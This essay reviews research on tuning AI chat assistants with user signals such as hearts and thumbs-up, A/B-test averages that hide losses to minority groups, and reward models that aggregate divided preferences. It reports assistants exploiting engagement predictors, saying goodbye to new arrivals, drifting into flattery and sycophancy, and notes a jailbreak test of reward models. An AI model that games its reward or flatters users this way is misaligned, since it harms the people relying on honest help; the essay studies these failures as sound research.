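The assistant learned to say goodbye because people often use hearts as a friendly way to close a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, so the predictor gave farewells high scores. But farewells can explain only a little of the gain in hearts. At the aggressive weight, about 21,000 more replies per million contained "bye". If these received hearts at twice the usual rate of one in a thousand, they would have added about 21 extra hearts per million messages, while the actual gain was about 280.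 Most of the extra hearts must have come from the warmer tone of ordinary replies, which is much harder to recognise as a fault than a misplaced goodbye.

None of this was visible in the heart count. The researchers noticed the goodbyes by reading replies and confirmed the change in tone with a sentiment classifier. They concede that this kind of inspection doesn't scale and could miss subtler changes.

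HH prolonged conversations too much, whereas the assistant trained on hearts cut them short. Cutting conversations short could easily drive users away, even though hearts had correlated with retention before training. Han and colleagues report no retention figures for the three versions, so it is unclear whether that correlation held after training.

The published margins of error are also too narrow. Han and colleagues assigned users to versions at random but calculated the margins as if every prompt were independent, even though one enthusiastic user may give dozens of hearts. After a correction, the 28% rise (published interval 19% to 37%) would probably still be statistically significant, but the 9.7% rise (about 0.7% to 19%) might not be.

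### Fifteen versions of a chat character

Nie and colleagues' work on AI characters is a purer case of tuning for engagement. The team developed fifteen versions of the characters' model between January 2024 and April 2025. In each cycle, it collected conversations with the current version, had annotators judge replies to them, updated its reward models, trained a new version and ran an A/B test. The main reward came from the annotators' preferences, but the team also experimented with auxiliary rewards from models that predicted whether a user would, for example, press thumbs-up or send another message within ten minutes.

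Eight versions followed the public launch in July 2024. Asterisks in the table mark statistically significant changes in engagement. The win rates show how often a reward model scored the new version's replies higher than the old one's, on prompts from real users and on prompts from internal testing.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user prompts | Win rate, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
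| 8 | −0.38% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.73%* | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.09%* | +3.8%* | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.47%* | +18.2%* | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9%* | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.12%* | +19.4%* | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8%* | +11.2%* | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.41% | +5.0%* | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Six of the eight versions raised both breadth and depth. Nie and colleagues write that seven did, but in their own figures one version did not raise breadth and a different one did not raise depth. New features account for some of the gains. Version 9 let users ask for pictures, which by itself raised breadth by 1.7%, and version 10 began to send pictures unprompted. Even so, the overall trend is clearly upward. The characters also broke their creators' instructions less often, with the rate falling from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8.

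After version 12, the failure described earlier, the team began treating a win rate above 65% as a warning. That rule wouldn't have worked well on these eight releases, because versions 11 and 14 also exceeded 65% on user prompts and were among the most successful. Version 12 differed in having both the highest win rate on user prompts and the lowest on internal ones. Nie and colleagues also monitor the gap between the two rates, which looks like the better warning sign, although one failure isn't enough to establish that.

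The paper's response metrics also include no measure of flattery or false agreement. They cover needless refusals, preachiness, stock phrases and the share of replies with positive sentiment, which rose from 47% to 63% by version 8. The team counted this rise as an improvement, and it may well be one for characters meant to entertain, but the share would also rise if a character began to praise every plan a user described.

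### Four biases in user signals

Nie and colleagues found that models trained on user behaviour ranked versions fairly similarly to the preference model. But they judged these models unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning because of four biases that a model in training could exploit.

Users often ignore a clarifying question and press thumbs-up on the full answer that follows, so a predictor of thumbs-up learns to favour long answers over questions. An assistant trained on that predictor would guess what the user meant when it should ask. Ratings cluster at the end of conversations, when people say thank you and good night, so the predictor rewards pleasantries and flattery, much as Meta's heart predictor rewarded goodbyes. Predictors also give too much weight to the user's mood in earlier turns. If someone was already delighted before the last reply, a thumbs-up is likely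 whatever that reply contains.

The remaining bias matters most for groups of users. The ratio of positive to negative ratings differs greatly between types of use, such as romantic role-play and requests for pictures. A reward model can therefore predict ratings from the type of conversation, without evaluating the reply.

Suppose that 90% of rated replies in role-play are thumbs-up, compared with 50% in picture requests, and that the two uses supply equal numbers of ratings. A reward model that scores every role-play reply 0.9 and every picture reply 0.5 would rank a random liked reply above a random disliked one about 74% of the time, counting ties as half. The model would seem useful, but its scores wouldn't separate good replies from bad ones within either use. The 85% that Han and colleagues report for their heart predictor may partly reflect the same effect, since hearts also cluster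 in a few kinds of conversation.

Such a model does no harm when it only compares replies to the same prompt, because it gives them all the same score. It can do harm when a reply makes the conversation look like a different type. If role-play scores well, a character can raise its score by adding a little romance when it answers a request for a picture. The model's scores are also unreliable for comparing replies to different prompts. The main preference model had a related problem in that it gave lower scores to long conversations. When Nie and colleagues selected difficult prompts by their low average scores, role-play and romantic prompts appeared four times as often as they should have. They switched to selecting the prompts whose replies varied most in score.

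Nie and colleagues also decided against using predictions of user behaviour as direct rewards. They cite the failure of version 12 as one reason, though they never state outright that they had trained it on rewards from user signals. The predictions now help to rank candidate replies. For each prompt, the team generates several replies, picks the one with the best score, and trains the next version to imitate the chosen replies that clear a threshold. Of the five signals tested, only thumbs-up and continued conversation remained in use.

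Ranking limits the damage because it only chooses among replies that existing models already write, and it still gives most of the weight to annotators' preferences. But it does not guarantee good behavior. Han and colleagues also trained by picking the best of several replies, and after thousands of rounds their assistant said goodbye to people who had just arrived. The number of training rounds and the weight on the user signal probably matter more than whether a company calls the procedure ranking or reinforcement learning.

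### What real conversations catch

Companies still have good reasons to collect these signals. Paid annotators follow guidelines that researchers write, so they may pass on the researchers' mistakes about what users want. Users bring their own problems in their own words, and OpenAI still considers thumbs ratings often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Recent conversations can also improve training. Nie and colleagues trained one version on prompts sent to the latest model and another on older prompts, and the version trained on the newer prompts achieved 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth.

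The best example is Hindi speakers, whom Meta's characters often answered in English or with translations that nobody had requested. Part of the problem was that the preference model, the main reward, was biased towards English replies to Hindi prompts. The team collected failures from live traffic, trained on corrected versions and gathered extra comparisons to fix the preference model. On a set of hard cases, replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%, and unwanted translations from 64.4% to 1.1%.

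Nie and colleagues say that the examples of these failures came from live traffic, but not that thumbs or hearts drew attention to them. The case is therefore better evidence for reading the responses real users receive than for rewarding the ones they approve of. A thumbs-down is a crude measure, but it can still be useful because an engineer can open the conversation and see what happened. Training that uses ratings as a reward skips that check and reinforces whatever earns approval, including flattery.

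### Results by use and by language

Neither OpenAI's two posts nor the two Meta papers give A/B test results for separate groups of users. Han and colleagues come closest, with results by type of use. Among the ten most common uses, hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Anthropic also found Claude unusually sycophantic in conversations about relationships. The larger rise in hearts shows that training changed these conversations in a way people liked, but Han and colleagues don't report helpfulness scores by type of use. The average loss of helpfulness may have been similar across all uses, or it may have mainly affected people seeking relationship support.

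The CharacterFlywheel paper reports language match rates, meaning how often the model replied in the user's own language, for Spanish and two forms of written Hindi from version 13 onwards. In version 13 the rate was 62% for Hindi, 45% for Hindi in Latin letters and 58% for Spanish, which implies that about two in five replies to Spanish speakers were in the wrong language. Yet that version had the largest gain in depth of all fifteen, 19.4%. By version 15 the rate was 98% for Spanish and above 85% for both forms of Hindi.

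There are no match rates for version 12, so the mismatch may have been just as bad or worse before version 13. Nie and colleagues also do not publish engagement by language, so it is unclear whether Spanish and Hindi speakers shared in the gain. But a company that looked only at the average would have considered version 13 one of its best releases.

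## How an average can rise while a group loses

Imagine that a company could tell, for every conversation, whether the assistant had really helped. Its measure would be sound, and the surrogate paradox couldn't arise. But the company would still have to sum up millions of conversations, and it would usually do so with an average. As long as a new version doesn't change who uses the assistant or how often, its effect on that average is

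overall effect = (share of group 1 × effect on group 1) + (share of group 2 × effect on group 2) + …

A group can lose a great deal without lowering the average if its share is small enough. If the groups' shares also change, the average can rise even though every group loses.

### Dilution

Suppose every user has the same number of conversations, and a new version helps 95% of users slightly more often and the other 5% much less often.

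| | Share of users | Conversations helped, old version | Conversations helped, new version | Effect (points) | Share × effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | 95% | 70% | 72% | +2 | +1.9 |
| Small group | 5% | 60% | 40% | −20 | −1.0 |
| All users | 100% | 69.5% | 70.4% | +0.9 | +0.9 |

Out of every 10,000 conversations, the new version helps in 190 more of the large group's and 100 fewer of the small group's, so the total rises by 90. The total would fall only if the small group made up more than about 9.1% of users. This is the share s at which the small group's loss equals the large group's gain, so 20s = 2(1 − s) and s = 2/22. If the small group made up less than about 3.2% of users, the new version could help in none of that group's conversations and the total would still rise.

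Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues (2017), in *A Dirty Dozen*, describe a Bing test in which the groups were types of page. Microsoft was testing a new way of placing advertisements that was meant to raise revenue without showing more of them. Revenue rose by 2.3%, and the average number of advertisements per page fell by 0.6%. But the number rose by 0.3% on the pages people saw first after typing a query. It fell by 2.3% on pages that reloaded when people pressed the back button, and although there were fewer of these pages, the drop was large enough to bring the overall average down. The team cared most about the first pages, so it concluded that the change had missed its goal. Dmitriev and colleagues say they see such differences quite often, for example between countries, or when a feature fails in one version of one browser.

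Splitting the total into groups still doesn't show how many people lost, because each group's figure is itself an average. *Fairness through Experimentation* (Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues, 2020), a LinkedIn paper, describes an imaginary website with ten users who each visit once a day. A change that doubles total visits might double every user's visits, or it might more than quadruple some users' visits while others come less often.

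A test can't fully settle which of these happened, because each user sees only one version and nobody can observe how they would have fared with the other. In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) works out how small or large the share of users who lost could be, given the data. When the outcome is either success or failure, that share is at least as large as any fall in the success rate, and at most the old version's success rate or the new version's failure rate, whichever is smaller.

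If each user in the table has one conversation, between 20% and 60% of the small group lost, as did between 0% and 28% of the large group. Across all users, between 1% and 29.6% lost. Without the split, the range would have been 0% to 29.6%, so knowing about the small group proves that some people lost but in this case doesn't lower the maximum. That maximum is only a possibility. It would require the new version to fail 28% of the large group after the old one had helped them, and to help another 30% after the old one had failed them.

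### Departure

An average can also rise when a new version is worse for everybody. For example, two groups of equal size might both get slightly less help than before. If many people in the less satisfied group then leave, the more satisfied group counts for more of the average.

| | Share before | Helped before | Share after | Helped after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More satisfied group | 50% | 80% | 80% | 78% |
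| Less satisfied group | 50% | 50% | 20% | 48% |
| Everyone still using the assistant | 100% | 65% | 100% | 72% |

To account for this result, the formula needs a second part for the change in the mix of users:

change in average = sum of (old share × change in rate) + sum of (change in share × new rate).

The first part is −2, because both groups lost two points. The second part, which comes from the change in each group's share, is 0.3 × 78 − 0.3 × 48 = +9. Together they raise the average by 7.

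The improvement disappears if the company keeps counting the people who left. In an example with 200 original users, 100 in each group and one conversation each, the old version helped 130 of them, or 65%. If 75 people leave the less satisfied group and nobody leaves the other, and the new version helps 90 of the remaining 125, the success rate rises to 72%. Counted against all 200 original users, it falls to 45%.

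The idea comes from *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018), which covers systems such as speech recognisers. Developers usually train these systems to minimise the average error. People with a minority accent contribute little to that average, so they tend to get more errors. Some stop using the system and no longer supply data, so the next version, trained on the users who remain, may suit the minority even less.

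In their model, the number of users a group has in the next round is

present users × share who stay + newcomers,

and the share who stay falls as the group's error rate rises. They simulated two groups that began with equal numbers and similar accuracy, with 1,000 newcomers to each in every round. Chance made one group slightly smaller, and retraining then favoured the other. In most runs, the smaller group's accuracy dropped rapidly after about 300 rounds. A different training method, which gave extra weight to the examples with the largest errors, kept its accuracy at about 80%.

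Hashimoto and colleagues also ran a study of autocomplete with 1,000 crowdworkers. Each worker retyped ten tweets, in either African-American or standard American English, and then said whether they would keep using the program. With ordinary training, estimated retention was 70% for the African-American English tweets. With the alternative training it was 85%, though the other group did slightly worse. The researchers simulated departures from the workers' answers rather than observing them. They also grouped workers by the dialect of the tweets they retyped, regardless of the dialect they used themselves. The study therefore supports the claim that poor service makes people want to leave, but the spiral that follows was only simulated. An assistant could enter a similar spiral if its maker retrained it on the ratings or conversations of its current users.

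### Simpson's paradox

The departure example is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds in every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Dilution is different because the groups move in opposite directions, and the overall change lies between theirs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives the medical example from Edward Simpson's 1951 paper. Among men, 61% of treated patients recovered, compared with 57% of untreated ones. Among women, the figures were 44% and 40%. Overall, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recovered. The difference disappears in the totals because women, who recovered less often than men with or without treatment, made up 27 of the 40 treated patients but only 5 of the 12 untreated ones.

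An A/B test prevents this at the start by assigning users at random. In a large test, both versions then get nearly the same mix of users, including groups that nobody has thought to look for. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) demonstrates that Simpson's paradox is mathematically impossible when each group's share is the same on both sides of a comparison. But the mix has to stay equal. Under a theorem by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia, an action that helps every group must help the whole population, provided that it doesn't change the mix of groups.

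Departures violate this condition only when the two versions lose different people. In the simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, the share of a group that leaves in each round equals its error rate. Suppose the same rule applies each month to the two groups in the departure example, and nobody joins. After three months, the mix on the new version is about 81/19 and the average is 72.3%. The old version has also lost users, and its mix is about 80/20 with an average of 74.1%. An A/B test would correctly show that the old version is better, whereas a comparison with the 65% average of three months earlier would make the new one look better. For the A/B test to give the wrong result, the new version would have to drive away many people whom the old one would have kept.

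Voluntary ratings can recreate the paradox even if nobody leaves. Suppose one in ten users in each group rates the old version. One in ten of the more satisfied group also rates the new version, but only one in forty of the less satisfied group does. Four-fifths of the new version's ratings then come from the more satisfied group. If the raters are typical of their groups, approval rises from 65% to 72% even though both groups like the new version less. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021) traces reversals in that field to a similar cause, the process that determines which items users give feedback on.

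Selection can also occur within a single session. *Can you Trust the Trend* (2018) examines millions of answers on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. In the pooled data, answers written later in a session seem more likely to be accepted as the best answer. Among sessions of the same length, the trend reverses. Only long sessions contain late answers, and answers from long sessions are more likely to be accepted throughout the session. Similarly, ratings of an assistant might seem to improve as conversations go on because dissatisfied users quit early.

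A breakdown by group can mislead even when the total is right, because the change being tested can move users between groups. Dmitriev and colleagues describe a test of a new ranking algorithm at Bing, in which they divided users by whether they had seen a certain kind of extra link. Sessions per user rose significantly in both groups but not across all users, because the algorithm had changed who saw the links. For example, three users who see the links might have 10, 10 and 4 sessions, and two who don't might have 2 each. If the user with 4 sessions stops seeing the links, the average rises from 8 to 10 in the first group and from 2 to about 2.7 in the second, although everyone has as many sessions as before.

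The same could happen if a company compared only long conversations, or only conversations about relationships, since a warmer assistant may produce more of both. The company can avoid this problem by defining groups from users' behaviour before the test.

### Heavy and light users

So far, every user has held the same number of conversations. Now suppose 5% of users hold 20 a week and the rest hold 2. Out of every 100 users, the five heavy users hold 100 conversations a week and the other 95 hold 190. The heavy users therefore have about 34% of the weight in an average over conversations, compared with 5% in an average over users.

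If a new version raises the success rate by 2 points for light users and lowers it by 6 points for heavy users, the two averages disagree:

per user: 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 6 = +1.6

per conversation: 0.655 × 2 − 0.345 × 6 ≈ −0.8.

An average over users can hide a loss among heavy users. Averaging over conversations instead can hide a loss among everyone else. Suppose heavy users are 5% of users but account for 35% of conversations. If they gain 6 points and light users lose 2, the average over conversations rises by 0.8, even though 95% of users are worse off.

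eBay has seen the two kinds of average point in opposite directions in its own tests, according to Nie, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Dealing With Ratio Metrics in A/B Testing*. They illustrate this with an invented test in which success rates rise by 0.17 in both of two segments. The average over users also rises by 0.17, but the average over events falls by 0.10, because most of the activity has moved to the segment with the lower rate. They recommend looking at each segment separately when the two averages conflict. Dmitriev and colleagues generally prefer to average over users, partly because a few extremely active accounts then have less influence.

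Even an average over users can give heavy users too much weight, because a test includes only people who visit while it is running. In *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2019) imagine a website where half the users visit every day and the other half each have a 50% chance of visiting on any given day. In a one-day test, the daily users make up two-thirds of the sample. In their model, doubling the length of a test only halves the bias.

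Suppose the heavy users, who make up 5% of all users, come every day, and each light user has a two-in-seven chance of coming on any given day. The heavy users would then make up about 16% of the people in a one-day test, but only 5.5% in a week-long one. A week-long test would therefore represent these light users fairly well, but it would still miss most people who open the assistant once every few months, perhaps when something has gone badly wrong.

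### Rare, severe harm

Suppose a new version leads one user in 10,000 to empty a savings account, and that user rates the conversation one star instead of five. This lowers the average rating by 0.0004 stars. If the new version's friendlier tone also persuades one user in 1,000 to give five stars instead of four, that raises the average by 0.001 stars, for a net gain of 0.0006.

An average can reflect the severity of a rare disaster only if the scale is long enough to record it. A harm that affects a share s of users can lower the average by at most s times the length of the scale. A user who ruined a cake and a user who lost a fortune can both give one star. If the company could measure the effects in money, a loss of $40,000 for one user in 10,000 would lower the average by $4 per user, far more than most changes of tone could be worth.

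Companies have good reasons to use scales with limits. Dmitriev and colleagues note that such measures vary less, so small changes are easier to detect. An average in dollars could depend on whether a test of 10,000 people happened to include two disasters or none. Averages for small groups are similarly hard to measure reliably because they include so few people.

For the same reason, analysts often cap or remove extreme values. Microsoft tested a slide show with 16 pictures instead of 12 on MSN's home page. Some people used it so much more that a filter classified them as bots and excluded them, so the test showed a fall in engagement. After the team adjusted the filter, the test showed a large rise. Such a filter could easily misclassify someone in a manic episode who sends an assistant hundreds of messages in one night.

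Another option is to report the average effect on the worst-affected users, such as the bottom 1%. Kallus shows that an ordinary test can't determine this figure exactly either, because it depends on how the same people would have fared with the other version.

### When the average is enough

Almost every update makes something worse for someone, so a company that refused to release any update that did so would release very little. In the dilution example, the large group would not get its 190 extra helpful conversations. Averages are also simple, and Saint-Jacques and colleagues point out that they let a company project totals. If a feature raises average visits by 5%, a site with a million visits can expect about 50,000 more.

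Judging an update only by its effect on the worst-off group would be too strict for most decisions. Hashimoto and colleagues base their approach on the philosopher John Rawls's principle of making the worst-off group as well off as possible. They acknowledge that some critics find the principle extremely risk-averse, and that others would still add up everyone's welfare but give more weight to gains for people who have little.

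Saint-Jacques and colleagues use a compromise of this kind, the Atkinson index, which economists developed to measure income inequality. It reduces an average according to how unequally the quantity is spread, and a parameter, ε, represents how strongly the decision-maker objects to inequality. To choose ε, the researchers ask people to imagine that half of a company's users account for 95% of visits, then ask how many visits they would give up to reduce that share to 70%.

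In the dilution example, with ε = 1 the discounted average rises from 69.5 to 69.9, so the update still looks worthwhile. With ε = 2 it falls from 69.4 to 69.2. The decision to release the update therefore depends on the choice of ε, which is a value judgement, even when everyone agrees on the data. The index also wouldn't change if two equally large groups swapped scores.

The ordinary average is a reasonable guide when losses are small, scattered and reversible. Scattering matters because companies release many updates. Suppose each of a hundred updates raises the success rate by 0.02 points for 95% of users and lowers it by 0.2 points for the other 5%. If a new random 5% loses each time, about 97% of users end up better off. If the same people lose every time, they lose 20 points in total while everyone else gains 2, as in the dilution example, even though no single update would have looked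 alarming.

Someone who gets a worse recipe can ask again, try a competitor or wait for the next update. If the company later notices the problem and restores the old version, that person has suffered little harm, but the fix doesn't help someone who has already spent their savings.

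## One reward for users who want different things

A company calculates the averages in the last section after building a new version of its assistant. Training involves an earlier kind of averaging that is harder to see. A reward model gives each reply a single score, although the people whose choices it learned from may have wanted different replies. The scores are closer to the result of an election than to a measure of each reply's average value to people, and the highest-scoring reply can be the one with the lowest average value.

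### Fitting one score to many people

Under the Bradley–Terry formula from the first section, the chance that someone prefers one reply to another depends only on the gap between their scores. To fit the scores, a program starts from arbitrary values and calculates the probability they give to each recorded choice. The negative logarithm of that probability is the penalty, which is 0.11 for a probability of 90% and 2.3 for a probability of 10%. The program then adjusts the scores to minimize the total penalty.

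Suppose people chose A over B in 70% of comparisons. The best-fitting gap between their rewards is the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3, or about 0.85 points. That gap could come from a population in which everyone picks A 70% of the time, or from one in which 70% of people always want A and 30% always want B. The pooled record of choices looks the same in both cases, but giving everyone A works fairly well in the first population and fails 30% of people in the second.

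*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's training data. Examples include who is choosing and what instructions they were given. A dataset may combine choices by raters told to pick the more helpful reply with choices by raters told to pick the less harmful one.

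They imagine a company that tunes a college-admissions assistant on its customers' choices. Most customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, US government aid for low-income students. Training therefore makes the assistant mention the grants less often. This is slightly better for most customers and much worse for those who need the money to go to college.

The formula may also fit the pooled choices badly. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out that a type of model that explains each individual's choices may not explain the choices of the whole population.

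### An election by Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there is hidden context, standard preference learning ranks replies by their Borda count, the average chance that a reply wins when people compare it with each alternative. This is essentially a voting rule in which candidates earn points for their place on each ballot. The theorem assumes unlimited data, that all pairs are compared equally often, and that the reward model is flexible enough to give any reply any score.

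The reason is fairly simple. At the best fit, changing a reply's score slightly in either direction can't reduce the penalty. That is true only when the number of wins the scores predict for the reply equals the number it actually had. Against the same opponents, a reply with a higher score always has more predicted wins, so ranking replies by score gives the same order as ranking them by wins. (The proof in the paper adds a small penalty for extreme scores, which doesn't change the order.)

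Suppose users show an assistant a business plan, and the assistant can give a flattering, balanced or blunt reply. Of these users, 90% are only playing with the idea and like the flattering reply best. The other 10% are about to invest their savings and know they need criticism, so they rank the flattering reply last.

| Reply | Value to the 90% | Value to the 10% | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
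| Flattering | 1.0 | −5 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Balanced | 0.9 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| Blunt | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The flattering reply wins 90% of its comparisons with each of the other two. The balanced reply always beats the blunt one but wins only 10% of its comparisons with the flattering one, so its Borda count is (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55. Fitting the formula to these results gives the flattering reply a score about 1.5 points higher than the balanced one and 3.9 points higher than the blunt one. Training then pushes the assistant towards flattering everyone, although the flattering reply has the lowest average value of the three.

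### What the votes leave out

If flattery were worth 0.4 to the cautious 10% instead of −5, they would still rank it last, so no vote would change and the reward model would learn the same scores. But the average value of flattery would rise to 0.94, making it the best of the three replies. Because the votes are the same in both cases, no method could determine from these votes alone which reply is best on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

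A company that trains on pooled choices might therefore fail to serve even its users as a whole. In the original example, each of the 90% gains 0.1 from flattery over a balanced reply, while each of the cautious 10% loses 6, so the cautious users lose more in total than the others gain.

Pooling does less harm when the disagreement is just noise. If people's opinions of each reply vary independently around its average value, and in the same way for every reply, the Borda ranking generally matches the ranking by average value. Disagreement over which of two recipes is clearer may be like this. Flattery doesn't meet this condition because its value varies much more from person to person than a balanced reply's does.

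The result also depends on which alternatives people compare. Suppose 60% of users rank a candid reply first, a gentle one second and an evasive one last, while the other 40% rank the gentle reply first, the evasive one second and the candid one last. The candid reply beats each of the others by 60 to 40, and it may also have the highest average value. But the gentle reply has the higher Borda count, 0.7 against 0.6, because everyone prefers it to the evasive one. If the developers had left out the evasive reply, which no one ranked first, the candid one would have won.

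This gives raters a reason to lie. If the 60% falsely claim to prefer evasive replies to gentle ones, the gentle reply's Borda count falls to 0.4 and the candid reply wins.

### How much noisy choices reveal

So far, everyone has chosen the reply that is worth more to them, however small the difference. Real people choose less consistently when they care less. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume that each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry formula in which a reply's score is its value to that person. Pooled choices then carry some information about how much the difference between replies matters to people.

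In the business-plan example, someone in the majority would then pick the flattering reply over the balanced one only 52.5% of the time, because the difference of 0.1 hardly matters to them. Someone in the minority would pick the balanced one 99.8% of the time. Overall, the flattering reply would win only 47% of these comparisons, and the reward model would give the balanced reply the highest score. But if people were ten times as sensitive to differences in value, the flattering reply would win 66% of the time and come first again. So consistent raters, whom companies usually want, can make this problem worse.

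Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by what they call distortion, the best achievable average value divided by the average value the trained model delivers. A distortion of 2 means that users get half of what they could have had. They put all values on a scale from 0 to 1. A parameter β represents how consistently people choose, and someone picks a reply worth 1 over a reply worth 0 with probability 1/(1 + e^−β). If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

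(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β).

This is about 1.08 when β is 1, 2.07 when β is 4, and 5 when β is 10.

To prove it, they construct a population in which every reply wins half its comparisons. With β = 4, for example, suppose that 17% of users get a value of 1 from one special reply and nothing from the others, while the remaining 83% get 0.1 from every other reply and nothing from the special one. The first group almost always chooses the special reply, and the much larger second group leans slightly against it, so the two effects cancel out. Yet the special reply is worth 0.17 on average, and each of the others about 0.08. More data of the same kind wouldn't reveal this, but several choices from each user might, because the special reply's supporters would choose it repeatedly.

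Standard training can do worse than this limit. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a reward model to people's choices and trains the assistant against it, normally keeps the new model close to its starting point. Suppose the training data contain many examples of an excellent reply C, but the assistant can only write A or B. With β = 4, let 94% of users value C at 1, A at 0.25 and B at 0. The other 6% value only B, at 1. Both A and B lose to C more than 92% of the time, but B loses slightly less often because the 6% almost always choose it over C. If most comparisons in the data involve C, the reward model scores B above A, although A is worth about four times as much on average. Gölz and colleagues show that this kind of loss can grow exponentially with β.

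Nash learning from human feedback avoids it by looking for a mixture of replies that no other permitted mixture would beat in pairwise votes, instead of scoring each reply separately. Its guarantee is the best possible, but the method still works from votes. If people always choose the reply that is worth more to them, the flattering reply beats both alternatives, so Nash learning selects it too.

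Researchers still dispute how badly ordinary RLHF performs in practice. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version that limits extreme rewards and concludes that RLHF is "a decent utilitarian aligner", meaning it does reasonably well at raising average value. Nika Haghtalab co-wrote both papers. The later one focuses on the mismatch between the replies in the training data and those the model would write itself, which causes the trouble with reply C.

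### Scores that show disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that estimates a range of values for each reply instead of one score. In one version, it gives each reply a mean and a variance. Training adjusts both until, in random draws from two replies' ranges, each reply scores higher as often as people chose it. A reply that divides people should get a wide range, so engineers can tell that something is missing from the data. Unlike ordinary statistical uncertainty, this spread doesn't disappear as more data arrive.

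They tested it on a public dataset of paired replies, in which raters had judged half the pairs on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. Differences between replies accounted for 77–89% of the variation in a reward model's estimated values when it was trained on one half, but only 53% when it was trained on both. The method had therefore detected the hidden context without any information about it.

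A company can also use the range to make its assistant more cautious, by lowering the score of any reply whose range is wide. One test used jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 25.1% of these prompts. A version of the new method did so on 32.1%, but adding the penalty for a wide range reduced this to 13.4%. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness stayed at 66.2%, slightly below the ordinary model's 68.2%.

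These results date from 2023 and cover only reward models, because the team didn't train an assistant on them. The hidden context was also a difference in instructions, with each half of the data following its own rule, and people's needs may not separate so neatly. Penalising divisive replies would probably help in the business-plan example, where the flattering reply is the divisive one. But blunt replies also divide people, so a company that penalised every divisive reply could end up with an assistant that never told anyone bad news.

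### Protecting the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) changes the training objective. It fits a separate reward model to each group, then trains the assistant to raise the average reward of the group where it is lowest. Users don't have to be sorted into groups in advance. The method starts with several reward models, assigns each user to the one that best predicts their choices, refits each model to its assigned users, and repeats the last two steps. This requires several choices from each user and a record of who made them.

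The researchers first tested a single reward model without this protection. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different tastes and trained the model on their pooled choices, making one group progressively smaller.

| Majority to minority in training | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Accuracy weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
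| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

At ten to one, the model predicts the minority's choices worse than a coin toss, because it has learned the majority's tastes and applies them to everyone. The paper's totals give the two groups equal weight, so they fall from 68.6% to 56.8%. The last column instead weights the groups by their share of the training data, as a company would if it tested the model on a random sample of its users. By that measure, the model seems as accurate at ten to one as at one to one.

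Chakraborty and colleagues then trained a language model, Tulu2-7B, and had GPT-4 compare its answers with the original model's. On one pair of groups, the model trained on data split ten to one between the groups won 55% of comparisons by the majority's standard and 45% by the minority's. The version trained to help the worst-off group won 57.5% and 60%, respectively. The test used only 50 prompts, so the difference for the majority means little, but the minority's gain is more substantial. The method soon sorted all the users into the right groups, but they were simulated and had deliberately opposed tastes, so real users would be harder to sort.

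*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) requires group labels from the start and adds them to each prompt. It trains the assistant directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. The method gives a group more weight as its errors accumulate, so training concentrates on the groups the model currently predicts worst. In a test on Gemma-2B, a small language model, with survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, it reduced the worst group's error and narrowed the gap between groups.

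The second and fifth groups gained weight. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, those were Egypt and Japan. Japan supplied the most data, so a group can do badly without being small. A large error also doesn't necessarily mean that a group benefits little from the assistant. People who choose inconsistently are hard to predict however well the assistant serves them, so a method that weights groups by their errors may keep giving them weight for no good reason.

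These tests used models that were small even in 2024, and they are now mainly of historical interest. Later work has tried to guarantee benefits for groups instead of accurate predictions of their choices. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) extends the guarantee of Nash learning from the whole population to every group on a list. The groups may overlap, so a user can count as a woman, a parent and a coffee expert at once. The method keeps one mixture of replies for each group, gives each user a blend of the mixtures for their groups, and updates all of those mixtures after a single comparison.

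They tested it on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, whose choices they simulated from the ratings. Ordinary Nash learning increased average satisfaction compared with serving a random coffee, but reduced it for several groups. Under Nash learning, the best achievable satisfaction for the worst-served group was 28% higher than what that group got. This gap was 12% with random coffees and 8% with the new method.

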